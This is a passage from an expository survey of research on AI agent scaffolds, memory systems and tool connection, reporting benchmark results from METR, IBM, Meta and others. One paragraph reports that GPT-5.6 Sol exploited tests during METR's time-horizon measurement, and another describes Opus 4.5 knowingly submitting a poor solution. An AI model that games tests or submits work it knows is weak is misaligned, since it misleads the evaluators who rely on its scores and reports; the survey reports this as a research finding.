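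A 40-fold difference in tokens also need not mean a 40-fold difference in cost, because providers charge less for text that the model has just read. DeepSeek charges about 3% of the full price for this repeated text, and the provider of GLM-5.3-Flash charges about 29%.

A scaffold with more structure doesn't always cost more to run. In Starace's experiment, models in ReAct made an average of 22 tool calls per run on the harder questions, compared with about nine in the multi-role scaffold and six in the planner-then-executor. Gemini with the planner-then-executor was the most accurate combination on those questions and also the cheapest, at $0.23 per correct answer. Sonnet in the multi-role scaffold was the most expensive, at $1.20, although some of that cost came from runs that the software fault ended.

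Gundlach and colleagues measured the 100-fold cost differences against a general-purpose scaffold on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code. To search the web, for instance, it has to write and run a program. An awkward baseline makes every alternative look efficient, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that many of the same scaffolds would have looked even better against a baseline without tools.

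Developers can also make a scaffold more expensive without making it better. Liu and Han cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold, all running the same model. Scores did not improve significantly, but token use nearly doubled.

### Scaffolds that suit some models and not others

Gundlach and colleagues also asked whether models or scaffolds explain more of the variation in performance. They converted each accuracy p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because a percentage point is harder to gain near the top of the scale. On this measure, a gain from 94% to 95% equals a gain from 50% to about 55%. A regression that predicted the log-odds from the benchmark and the logarithm of the price explained about 52% of the variation. Adding the identity of the scaffold improved the fit more than adding the identity of the model did.

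They accounted for the benchmark first because most of the scaffolds run on only one, and an easy benchmark would otherwise make its scaffold look good. The result is still weaker evidence for scaffolds than it seems. Better models usually cost more, so holding price constant removes part of the models' contribution. The 18 models, though released at various dates, were also all frontier models, and a wider range would probably explain more of the variation.

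A regression of this kind assumes that a scaffold has the same effect on every model, but the effect often depends on the model. Statisticians call this an interaction, and in the notation used earlier it means that P(m, s′) − P(m, s) differs from P(m′, s′) − P(m′, s). On ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific programming tasks, a scaffold that has the model debug its own code made every model more accurate and cheaper. On GAIA, a new scaffold helped some models and hurt others. Gundlach and colleagues found about as many mixed cases like this as uniform ones.

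Liu and Han also found interactions, and traced one to a likely cause. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set of tasks, OpenCode solved 8 to 9 points fewer than the other two scaffolds. The model sometimes wrote a response longer than the limit allowed. Claude Code then prompted it to continue, but OpenCode did not, so 34 of OpenCode's attempts ended there, and 33 of them failed. When Liu and Han raised the limit and reran the affected tasks, OpenCode solved 99 of 146 instead of 86, although a difference of that size could still be due to chance. The missing instruction to continue may therefore have lowered this model's score by several points, but it would not affect a model that writes shorter responses.

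With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, by contrast, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest tasks. The choice of scaffold also affects how large a model upgrade appears to be. When V4.1-Flash replaced V4-Flash, the number of hard tasks solved rose from 19 to 27 in OpenCode and from an average of 22 to 23.5 in Claude Code, but fell from 22 to 20.5 in mini-SWE-agent, though the samples are small.

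Training can also create interactions between models and scaffolds. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) found that models fine-tuned on records of work in one scaffold, OpenHands, did well there but much worse in others, while the same models without this training showed no such gap. Liu and Han report that the losses reached 29 points. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic gains a similar advantage by training Claude inside Claude Code. They note that Claude models did exceptionally well in that scaffold on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research.

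More recent comparisons give this idea little support. In Liu and Han's tests on the 45 hard tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 in three runs in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the larger set, Claude Code was about 2 points ahead, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also did no better in DeepSeek's own scaffold. Perhaps the large developers train their models in enough different settings to avoid the problem that Thangarajah and colleagues found in fine-tuned models.

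### Why the results differ

The type of task probably explains much of the difference. An agent that answers GAIA questions has to find information on the web, and a poor search tool may keep it from finding the answer. In a software repair task, nearly everything the agent needs is in the project folder, and a command line is enough to reach it. Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code, then separately removed the command line, and also tested a release from a year earlier. Each time, Claude Opus 5 solved at most one task more or fewer than usual. For a strong model on such tasks, extra tools mostly give it other ways to do what it can already do.

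The baseline matters for accuracy as well as for cost. Liu and Han mention a scaffold that scored 19.1% on a coding benchmark with a minimal adapter, the software that connects the scaffold to the benchmark, and 73.4% with a full one. An experiment that used the minimal adapter would have found a very large scaffold effect, most of it due to the poor connection. METR's baselines, by contrast, were strong. Preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so METR compared each commercial scaffold with whichever of its own two had seemed better for that model.

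To save money, Starace also switched off extended reasoning, the thinking a model writes out before it answers, in all five models. A separate planning phase may partly replace this reasoning, which would make the planning scaffolds look more useful than they are in normal use. When Liu and Han switched off reasoning in one Qwen model, its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose slightly in Claude Code and OpenCode.

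Limits on tokens and time can favour one scaffold over another. METR's rerun makes this an unlikely explanation for its result with Claude Code. It is a bigger concern in Vats and Golev's experiment, where every attempt had 15 minutes and Goose and OpenHands-SDK were stopped after 40 turns, but OpenCode's turns could not be capped. In Liu and Han's experiment, the context window was sometimes the limit. mini-SWE-agent does not shorten its history, and with Qwen3.8-27B, 11 of its 45 attempts at the hard tasks overflowed the window, compared with at most one in the scaffolds that use compaction. This did little to lower its success rate, because most of these attempts were at tasks that the other scaffolds also failed. Compaction may matter more on longer tasks, where an agent can fill the window while still on course to succeed.

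METR also points out that developers mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively and often check on the work, whereas its own tests run without any human input. This difference may explain some of the failures it saw. GPT-5 in Codex often finished with a short report and an offer to do more, although there was no user to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. A developer who was watching could have told it to try again.

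This may be why METR's result seems wrong to many engineers. The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the improvement in coding agents between April and December 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex rather than from better models, and criticises METR for not testing them. A reply points out that METR had tested both. But a test in which an agent works alone cannot measure how much a scaffold helps a person direct and check the agent, so the engineers' impression and METR's measurements could both be right. The post's evidence is not strong, though, because its main example is November 2025, when Opus 4.5 and a major update to Claude Code arrived together.

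None of these experiments had a person reviewing the work, so the small effects in the coding studies also don't show that better human oversight would add little.

### Do model rankings survive a change of scaffold?

Scaffolds could change models' scores without changing their ranking, so Gundlach and colleagues compared rankings across scaffolds using Kendall's τ. It is 1 if every pair of models keeps its order, −1 if every pair is reversed, and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The probability that a random pair keeps its order is (τ + 1)/2. On GAIA, τ was 0.17, so two models had about a 58% chance of keeping their order when both changed scaffold. Rankings stayed similar across scaffolds on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems. On CORE-Bench Hard, model rankings under one specialised scaffold and Claude Code were negatively correlated.

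The results in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) look far more reassuring. The data cover eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. In the relevant test, Ndzomga selected a small subset of tasks using results from all scaffolds but one, then used that subset to rank the agents in the remaining scaffold. The best selection methods reached an average τ of 0.80, which means they put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. Predictions of the actual scores were much less accurate and explained about 65% of the variation.

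This test checks whether a few tasks can replace the whole benchmark when a new scaffold is introduced. Each model uses the same scaffold in the short version as in the full one, so a model that does poorly in that scaffold will rank low in both. Ndzomga's method can therefore work very well even if a different scaffold would change the models' ranking.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, address the reshuffling directly. They split the variation in results into parts that belong to the models, the scaffolds, the tasks and their combinations. If a benchmark has many tasks, their measure of agreement between two scaffolds comes close to

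σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MA),

where σ²_M is the variation between models that persists across scaffolds and σ²_MA is the variation that depends on which model is in which scaffold. A value of 1 means that all scaffolds rank the models in the same way. A general improvement that lifts every model equally affects neither term, because it leaves the order unchanged.

Estimates of the model ranking's reliability range from 0.15 on Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. They are very uncertain, since the leaderboard has only two or three scaffolds for each benchmark. The 95% interval for Online Mind2Web runs from almost zero to 0.58. Adding tasks would hardly help, because the uncertainty comes from having so few scaffolds. Even with infinitely many tasks, the reliability on Online Mind2Web would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

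CORE-Bench Hard has the best agreement here but a negative correlation in Gundlach and colleagues' analysis, even though both analyses use the same leaderboard. The negative correlation comes from a single pair of scaffolds, one of which was Claude Code running Claude models. Those models are few and fairly similar, so small changes in score can reverse their order. Hardy and colleagues combined results from 34 model configurations with a much wider range of ability, which makes a stable ranking easier to get.

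The same benchmarks rank fixed combinations of model and scaffold very reliably, with reliability values between 0.94 and 0.99. A company choosing a finished product can therefore put some trust in a leaderboard of these combinations. If it plans to put a model in its own scaffold, it has less reason to trust the leaderboard and would do better to test the leading models in that scaffold.

### Newer models and simpler scaffolds

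METR expected to repeat its comparison as new models came out, but measuring their time horizons has become difficult. METR ran GPT-5.6 Sol in ReAct and estimated its time horizon at 11.3 hours if runs that exploited the tests counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*). The scaffold can also influence how often a model exploits a test, so a difference between two scaffolds might reflect cheating rather than ability. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, describes capabilities as also "getting harder to measure".

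In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed in a minimal scaffold that gave it only screenshots. Earlier Claude models had struggled with the game even in scaffolds with additional tools, such as maps or navigation aids. This is consistent with models gradually becoming able to do work that their scaffolds used to do.

This result comes from only one game, however, and a model that can finish without a map might still finish faster with one. Some parts of the scaffold also remained useful. In another game, Anthropic found that access to stored notes improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as the older Claude Opus 4.8's.

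## Experiments on agent memory

Researchers who study agent memory usually keep the model fixed and change only what it can recall. They have found that memory can help a lot, have no effect, or make an agent do worse. The results depend in large part on whether the agent could easily have found the information again, and whether its notes were still true when it used them.

### Clearing, summarising and saving

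The simplest way to manage a context window is to delete text from it. Once the agent in the logout case has found the restarts in a long server log, it rarely needs the log again. In 2025, Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* introduced context editing, which removes old tool requests and results as the window fills up and leaves the rest of the conversation unchanged.

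Compaction replaces older messages with a summary. In *MemGym* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the scaffold compacted the history at 100 messages or 32,000 tokens, whichever came first. When compacting, the scaffold has to keep each tool request together with its result, because some providers reject a history that contains only one of the two. If a provider rejected the history, the model would never receive the request, but the agent would seem to have failed the task.

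Agents often repeat work after compaction. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) examined 16 runs of a small coding agent built on the Gemma 4 model and found that 53 of the 83 exact repeats of an earlier action came after a compaction. Showing the agent its last finding again each time, an obvious remedy, made no measurable difference to its results.

An agent can also save information before it disappears. Anthropic's memory tool lets the model create, read, update and delete files in a folder that persists between sessions. An agent with only a few notes can read them all, but a larger collection needs retrieval. The scaffold typically converts each note into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the note's meaning, and returns the notes whose embeddings are closest to that of the current task. Some systems search by keyword instead. Others keep one running summary, or a table of facts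 in which a new value replaces the old one.

### One fact, from discovery to deletion

Suppose the agent discovers that the web service keeps its users' sessions in the server's working memory, so that every restart logs everyone out. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, describe a memory system that would store this as a key, "where sessions are kept", and a value, "server memory". Once three observations support the fact, it becomes a candidate with the score

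q = (s + 1)/(s + f + 2),

where s counts the observations that support it and f those that contradict it. Three supporting observations give a score of 0.8. This is above the threshold of 0.6, so the fact becomes active and the agent can retrieve it. When users complain about lost sessions a month later, the agent finds the note and checks the restart times before it reads any code.

Then a colleague moves the sessions to a database. The agent still retrieves the old note and discovers that it is wrong only by acting on it. Each failure adds one to f. The score alone would take nine failures to fall below 0.3, the threshold for removal. The system therefore also checks the most recent outcomes and revokes a fact if fewer than 34% of them support it, which can happen after two or three failures. A revoked fact goes into an archive, where a person can look it up but the agent no longer retrieves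 it.

Correcting the fact may not be enough, because the agent may have drawn conclusions from it. It might have noted, for example, that updates should go out at night, when fewer users are logged in. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026), accuracy was 90.7% when the system corrected the original fact but kept an outdated conclusion, and 99.6% when it removed the conclusion too.

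Deletion can also remove facts that are still correct. *StaleBench* (2026) tested a system that looks up the five stored facts nearest to each new statement and has a model keep, rewrite or delete each one. The model sometimes deleted facts that the new statement did not affect, and for 13.3% of the facts, retrieval afterwards found no version. Similarly, an agent that learned about the new database might delete a correct note about where the server keeps its logs.

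Sometimes an agent gets no signal that the world has changed. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) gives the example of an agent that remembers an identical payment task, skips looking up the recipient and sends the money to a stranger. Rules for updating notes can't prevent this, since no new information arrives. The agent has to check the live system before it relies on the note, which in the logout case means opening one configuration file. But the note saves no work if checking it takes as much work as solving the problem again.

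### Gains from clearing text and keeping notes

On an internal set of search tasks, Anthropic found that context editing, which deletes text from the context window, improved performance by 29%. Combining it with the memory tool, which saves text, improved performance by 39%. If both figures are relative to the same baseline, adding the memory tool to context editing improved performance by only about 8% (1.39/1.29), and most of the benefit would then have come from context editing. In a separate web-search test of 100 turns, context editing cut token use by 84% and let agents finish work that would otherwise have exceeded the context window.

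Anthropic published no absolute scores, so a 39% improvement could mean a rise from 10% to 14% or from 60% to 83%. It also gave no result for the memory tool alone.

Anthropic reported that notes helped Claude Fable 5 three times as much as Opus 4.8 in Slay the Spire, a game where the player builds a deck of cards over many battles. It also reported that Fable 5 reached the final act three times as often. Both results are ratios without scores, so a threefold difference could be between one point and three or between ten and thirty. They also don't show whether Fable 5 wrote better notes or made better use of them. Giving each model the other's notes would help separate the two.

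An independent experiment on the game's sequel found a possible benefit but was too small to confirm it. In *AgenticSTS*, Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a scaffold that never shows the model the full record of its earlier decisions. For each decision, it assembles a new prompt from fixed instructions, the game's rules, summaries of past games and strategy guides. The agent won three games out of ten without stored material and six out of ten with the strategy guides, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.37). Summaries of past games added no wins. People had written some of the guides, so even a real gain would not show that the agent had learned from its own experience.

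### Lessons from an agent's own history

IBM researchers tested that kind of learning directly. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first runs an agent on practice tasks. The same model then reads the record of each attempt and writes one to three short lessons about what to do differently. The benchmark's checks determine whether an attempt succeeded, so the system doesn't rely on the model to evaluate its own work.

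Many of these lessons are near-duplicates, so the system merges similar ones into guidelines and records how many lessons each guideline came from. For DeepSeek-V3.2, 147 attempts produced 290 lessons, which the system merged into 191 guidelines. Of these, 144 were each based on only one lesson. On a new task, the scaffold adds either all the guidelines or a selection of them to the prompt.

The tests used AppWorld, which simulates nine everyday applications, such as email and payments, that agents operate by writing code. The table shows the share of test tasks each model completed and the share of its earlier failures that memory eliminated.

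| Model | No memory | Best result with memory | Guidelines used | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 95.2% | 207 (all) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.5% | 94.6% | 12 | 43% |
| GLM-5 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 72 (all) | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8% | 89.3% | 191 (all) | 47% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.4% | 64.6% | 87 (all) | 3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.9% | 55.4% | about 29 | 26% |

DeepSeek kept improving as it received more guidelines. A list of 12 raised its score by 2.9 points and the full set raised it by 9.5, so most of the gain came from lessons that a summary would have dropped as too specific. The weakest model, gpt-oss-120b, did better with fewer guidelines. It scored 51.2% with its full set of 199, about four points lower than with a selection of 29. The team tested Opus 4.6 only with the 12-guideline list, so it might have scored higher with more.

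Between identical DeepSeek runs, about 32 of the 168 tasks changed outcome, although the total stayed nearly the same. Jayaram and colleagues treat differences of fewer than five tasks, or about three points, as noise. DeepSeek's gain of 16 tasks is well above that threshold, but GPT-5.5's gain is right at it. The researchers also used the test tasks themselves to choose the best configurations, which somewhat inflates the results.

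Repeating the experiment in CUGA, IBM's own scaffold, makes the main finding more credible. GLM-5.3-Flash completed 87.8% of tasks without memory and 93.2% with all 164 of its guidelines, and both runs with memory beat both runs without. The guidelines increased token use by 36%. With DeepSeek, the full set used 78% more tokens, because the scaffold resends it to the model at every step. The 47 guidelines with the most support raised the completion rate by 5.9 points and token use by 27%.

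The gains from memory can be roughly compared with those from changing the model. Memory raised DeepSeek's score by 9.5 points, while switching to GLM-5 without memory would have raised it by 7.7. For gpt-oss-120b, memory added 15.5 points, but switching to Gemma would have added about 23. On this benchmark, better memory can raise scores as much as a better model can, though it can't make up for a very weak model.

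Some lessons were harmful. Several attempts had independently produced the guideline that an agent should keep requesting pages of results until a page held fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the application returned five items by default. The agent therefore treated the first page as the last, missed the remaining items, and failed a task it had passed without memory. The team rewrote the guideline by hand to tell the agent to set the limit itself and continue until a page came back empty. The system could not have caught the error automatically, because the support count measures how often a lesson arose, not whether it is right.

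An early trial in CUGA found no significant benefit from memory. The team later discovered that the software had never saved a new note. This failure produced no visible error, so a memory experiment that finds no effect should also show that the memory was working.

### A second model that gives reminders

IBM's agents must notice by themselves when a guideline applies. In *Remember When It Matters*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues at Meta (2026) gave this job to a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, which monitors the agent. After every step, it reads the task, the last eight messages and its own notes. It saves useful facts and failed attempts, and deletes notes that are wrong or outdated. Then it either writes a short reminder for the agent or does nothing. In one airline case, a customer claimed to have Gold status, but the records listed them as an ordinary member. The agent working alone paid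 compensation based on the claim, while the agent with memory received a reminder to rely on the records.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the working agent, reminders raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, from 37.6% to 45.9%. On τ²-Bench, which simulates customer-service conversations, the rate rose from 55.0% to 61.8%. When Opus 4.6 was also the working agent, the gains were 2.4 points on Terminal-Bench, only two tasks out of 85, and 2.5 points on τ²-Bench.

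The reminders require an extra call to a frontier model at each step, and Wu and colleagues don't report how many tokens or dollars this adds. A simpler alternative is to use Opus alone. It scored 66.2% on τ²-Bench, better than Sonnet with reminders from Opus, and 43.5% on Terminal-Bench, where it completed two fewer tasks than the pair. The pair might still cost less if the second model's limited input saves enough tokens, but it is impossible to tell without the token counts.

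It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from memory. In a follow-up test on τ²-Bench, the full system reached 61.2%, and a version that gave reminders without keeping notes reached 60.8%. Sonnet's average gain may therefore have come mainly from a stronger model's advice. But the results varied widely by domain. On the airline tasks, Sonnet's success rate was 68% alone, 62% with reminders but no notes, and 78% with the full system. On the telecom tasks, the version without notes did better than the full system.

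### Separating memory from reasoning

An agent that fails a long task may have lost a fact, reasoned badly or misused a tool, and the final result doesn't show which. *AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) isolates memory by testing it after the work is over. A memory system reads the complete record h of an agent's work and stores what it can in a memory, m = Build(h). For each question q about the record, such as which action made a later one possible, the system retrieves context, c = Retrieve(m, q), and a model answers using only that context. Every system works with the same model, so differences in the answers come from Build and Retrieve.

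Zhao and colleagues then separated these two stages in BabyAI, a simple grid world where they knew exactly which steps held each answer. The model answered 46% of questions correctly when given the original text of those steps, 37% when given HippoRAG2's stored version, and 27% when given MemoryBank's. When the systems also had to find the steps themselves, accuracy was 21% with HippoRAG2 and 26% with MemoryBank. Most of MemoryBank's drop in accuracy therefore happens in storage, while HippoRAG2 keeps more information but often fails to find it, so a better search would mainly help HippoRAG2.

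On records of real tasks, most memory systems did worse than giving the model the whole record. Qwen3-32B answered 51.8% of questions correctly when it read the record directly. The best existing memory system reached 46.1%, and the well-known Mem0 reached 21.0%. Zhao and colleagues blame methods designed for conversation, which can be summarized without losing much. An agent's logs contain little padding, so a summary is more likely to remove something important. *MemoWM* (2026) reports a similar pattern on this benchmark, with plain retrieval at 44.9% and MEM1, which repeatedly compresses its memory, at 15.0%.

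Zhao and colleagues' own system reached 57.2%. It records which events caused which. If the first retrieval is insufficient, it can follow those links or run a keyword search. Reading the whole record also became considerably less accurate as records grew beyond 32,000 tokens.

They conclude that memory design matters more than the underlying model. Moving from an 8-billion to a 32-billion-parameter model raised scores by an average of 0.038, while scores differed by up to 0.45 between memory designs. But this compares the average effect of one upgrade with the full range across many designs, including some very poor ones. When the models read the records directly, the same upgrade raised accuracy from 41.1% to 51.8%, and GPT-5.2 reached 72.3%. A poor memory system can evidently keep a better model from improving the results, because even a strong model can't use evidence the system has lost.

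An agent's ability to answer questions about finished work is easier to test than its ability to do new work, and the two seem to be correlated. Zhao and colleagues tested the same agent with each of six memory systems on two sets of interactive tasks. The correlation between question-answering accuracy and task success was 0.96 on one set and 0.98 on the other.

Xu and colleagues measure memory during live tasks. They run the same model on the same tasks with and without a memory system and report the difference. In most of these tests, the memory system is either an ordinary summary of older messages or a summary with set fields.

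| Tasks | Model | Memory | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Summary | 42.8% | 42.8% |
| Coding | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Summary | 44.0% | 43.0% |
| Coding | gpt-oss-120b | Summary | 22.3% | 19.1% |
| Customer service | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Summary | 50.0% | 58.7% |
| Customer service | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Structured | 57.6% | 60.1% |
| Web | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Structured | 34.3% | 38.6% |
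| Web | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Summary | 34.3% | 35.0% |

Xu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the difficulty of recovering lost information. A coding agent can reopen a file, but a customer-service agent can't reread what the customer said once it is gone from the history, and a web page may not show which items the agent has already dealt with. The explanation is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it appears in the table. The two customer-service baselines differ by 7.6 points, although the model and the number of tasks are the same, so some of the 8.7-point gain could come from chance or a difference in set-up.

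Other coding results are similar. *One Run Is Not Enough* cites VibeMemBench, on which 11 of 12 combinations of a coding model and a memory system did no better than the model without memory.

Memory helps far more when the agent has no other way to get the information. Xu and colleagues wrote research questions that require several linked facts, and replaced real names and numbers with invented ones so that models could not answer from training. On questions with five or six links, the score was 0.009 without memory and 0.52 with A-Mem, a system that connects related notes. Keyword search did best on questions with three links but fell behind A-Mem on the longest chains, probably because the facts in the middle of a chain share few words with the question.

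In AMA-Bench, A-Mem scored 31.9%, well below the model that read the full record. The two benchmarks compare memory with different alternatives. A-Mem is much better than no record, but not necessarily better than a record that still fits in the context window.

### When memory makes an agent worse

Zhou and colleagues give the clearest case of harmful memory. In their test, an agent learns which tool works for each kind of task, and the benchmark then changes which tool is right without notice. After the change, an agent with no memory succeeded 30.9% of the time. An agent with append-only memory, which keeps every note active, succeeded only 21.0% of the time because it kept following the old notes. The system that revokes contradicted facts reached 95.0%, and most of its errors came in the first few attempts. A version of the test with real files and tools gave almost the same results.

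A fixed program chose the actions in these tests, so they show how outdated notes can do harm but not how often language models would follow them. Zhou and colleagues describe the condition for harm with a simple inequality. Let ξ be the probability that retrieval returns an outdated note, η the probability that the agent follows it, and b the benefit from notes that are still correct. Append-only memory is worse than none when

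ξη > b.

For example, if an outdated note appears in 60% of tasks and the agent follows it half the time, the remaining notes must improve success by more than 30 percentage points to make up for it. A language model that can tell which of two notes is newer has a lower η, so old notes reduce its success less.

Revoking old facts can remove this harm and still leave an agent no better off than it would be without memory. In a test of changing user preferences, agents with append-only memory succeeded 13.8% of the time after a preference was reversed, compared with 83.7% for agents with no memory. A version of the system that revokes old facts and tests new ones before using them did about as well over the whole test as agents with no memory.

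*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tested language models on this problem. In one scenario, a customer and the agent agree on a refund and change the amount in a later session, then the customer asks for payment in another. The agent can learn the amount only from memory, so the success rate without memory is close to zero. With embedding retrieval, success on such updated facts ranged from 30% to 95%, depending on the model and the kind of task. With a running summary it was at least 80%, and with a table of facts at least 70%. Retrieval does worse because it returns the old amount and the new one together, with nothing to show which is current. The newer Claude Sonnet 5 also did worse with retrieval in the refund scenario, succeeding 75% of the time, compared with 100% with a summary or a fact table.

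Giving the model every earlier transcript also worked very well on updated facts, but it was expensive. In the simplest customer-service test, a session cost $0.00126 with full transcripts and $0.00066 with a fact table. Combining the table with retrieval worked worse than the table alone because retrieval brought back the outdated values.

The usefulness of a fact table depends on how well facts are extracted into it. When Mishra and Mishra replaced hand-written extraction rules with a language model, success on IT tasks that needed several facts at once fell from 100% to 40%. The model missed facts that the rules had caught.

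Even when retrieval works, the agent may not use the result. Retrieval supplied the current value in 55 cases, but the agent acted on it in only 30. The true number is somewhat higher, because the automatic check missed some values that the agent had used in a different format. Agents also often retrieve too little. *Recall or Recheck?* (2026) found that agents on mobile phones recovered only about half of the earlier records they needed, even with the strongest models.

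Refusing to use a memory is sometimes reasonable. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in only 75% of the refund cases even with full transcripts. It quoted the remembered amounts correctly but sometimes asked for a supervisor's approval, because the only evidence for a new amount was what the customer had said. A company might prefer that behaviour, although it counts as a failure on the benchmark.

Agents that overwrite old notes can still give outdated answers. *MoM* (2026) found that Mem0, which overwrites facts, did so 43.8% of the time with a short history and 59.2% with a history about 40 times as long. Mem0 registered only 8.6% of the changes, and when an update went wrong, there was no longer any way to tell the old value from the new one. A system that ranked old facts lower without deleting them gave outdated answers only 4–7% of the time.

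Overwriting can also destroy information that is still useful. *AMBER* (2026) compared two web agents after the environment had rejected an action. The agent that rewrote its memory usually lost the error message within two steps and repeated the rejected action an average of 1.95 times, compared with 1.29 times for the agent with append-only memory. The best compromise so far is probably to keep old facts but exclude them from ordinary retrieval, as Zhou and colleagues' archive does.

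### Stronger models and trained models

In most of these experiments, weak models used memory less effectively than strong ones. In Xu and colleagues' coding tests, summaries lowered gpt-oss-120b's score by about three points but did not lower Sonnet 4.5's. In IBM's tests, memory eliminated around 40% of failures for each of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek, but only 26% for gpt-oss-120b and almost none for Gemma. GLM-5 was an exception, a strong model that gained nothing from memory.

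Sonnet gained more than Opus from the reminders at Meta, which seems to show the reverse. But Opus wrote the notes for both, so Sonnet was getting help from a stronger model, whereas each of IBM's models had to learn from its own notes. Memory therefore probably becomes more useful as models improve, at least when they keep their own notes and still fail in ways that better information could prevent.

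Training can also teach a model to use notes. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) gave a small model an ordinary folder of files and trained it by reinforcement learning on shopping, coding, online research and machine-learning tasks. In one coding task, the model wrote a script to reproduce a bug and patched the code. It saved its goal, the test results and the next step in a file called CONTINUATION.md before the scaffold cleared its context. The model then read the file, checked the fix and submitted it.

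The training rewards only the outcome of the task. In its basic form, the method changes the model's weights θ in the direction

G · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ),

where G is the reward for the whole task and π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability of the model's response at step t, given the history it can see. If the task succeeds, the update makes all of the model's responses more likely, including the text of its notes. Over thousands of attempts, useful notes turn up more often in successful runs and become more common. Luo and colleagues used a more stable version of this method, called PPO, which judges results against what the model was expected to achieve and limits the size of each update.

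After 12,800 attempts, the model's average success rate had risen from 17.4% to 54.4%. The untrained model had the same folder and instructions to write a continuation file, so access to notes alone does not explain the gain. Adding Mem0 to the untrained model raised its score to only 19.7%. When Luo and colleagues left the note-writing responses out of the training signal, the trained model reached only 21.1%.

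Notes still accounted for part of the trained model's success. Blanking its saved files the first time its context was cleared lowered its success rate by 14.1 points, to about 40%. That was still far above the untrained model, so much of the improvement must have been skill stored in the weights. The notes' full contribution may be larger than 14.1 points, because the model could write new ones afterwards. More than half of the average gain came from the shopping tasks, where success rose from 11.6% to 97.1%, compared with a rise from 10.9% to 26.6% in coding.

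Wu and colleagues found that giving reminders also takes skill. When an untrained Qwen model with 27 billion parameters replaced Opus in giving reminders, it made the working agent slightly worse. After training, it raised a larger Qwen model's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 37.6% to 41.1%, a gain of three tasks.

These results suggest a partial answer to the argument between Patel and Lambert over continual learning. Notes work well for facts and procedures that a capable model could follow if told about them. For instance, one IBM assistant submitted an expense claim twice because it had not first converted the receipt to an accepted format. It saved the lesson and, on a later claim with a different employee and file type, converted the receipt first and submitted once. Such notes could cover many of the small workplace habits that Patel says models never pick up.

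Guidelines help much less when the model lacks the abilities a task needs. On AppWorld's medium-difficulty tasks, guidelines raised the share of scenarios in which DeepSeek passed every variant from 62.5% to 93.8%. On the hardest tasks, they raised gpt-oss-120b's share only from 4.8% to 9.5%. None of these experiments compared a copy of a model given notes from a period of work with a copy trained on the same work, so how much more the trained copy would learn is still unknown.

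## Experiments on connecting agents to tools

An agent's stored notes contain only what it has already found. It has to call a tool to learn anything new or to change anything. Better tool connection can mean giving an agent access to more systems or presenting the same tools to the model in a better way, and experiments have found large effects from both.

### From a description to a result

Suppose the hosting company in the logout case offers a tool for searching server logs. The scaffold first gives the model a schema, which contains the tool's name, a sentence about what it does and a list of its inputs, such as a server name and a start and end time. The model responds with a short structured text, normally in the JSON data format, that names the tool and fills in the inputs. After the usual permission check, the scaffold sends the request to the hosting company with the right credentials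 and passes the returned log lines to the model.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, standardises how an outside service publishes its tools, receives requests and returns results. Connecting 10 scaffolds to 50 services could take 500 separate pieces of software without a common standard, but only 60 with one, because each scaffold and each service needs just one piece.

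A new version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) came out in July 2026. It removes the sessions that MCP had relied on since its launch, according to PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* (2026). It also lets a scaffold keep a copy of a service's tool list for a set time, according to the MCP blog (2026). These changes make MCP easier to run on many servers, but they don't shorten the tool list the model has to read.

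### What can go wrong once a tool is connected

Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* lists choosing the wrong tool and giving it the wrong inputs as the most common failures. Choosing is difficult when tools have similar names, such as notification-send-user and notification-send-channel. Inputs can go wrong because a schema can say that a due date is text without specifying whether to write "2024-11-06" or "Nov 6, 2024". When Anthropic added sample calls to the tool descriptions, accuracy on complicated inputs rose from 72% to 90% in its internal tests.

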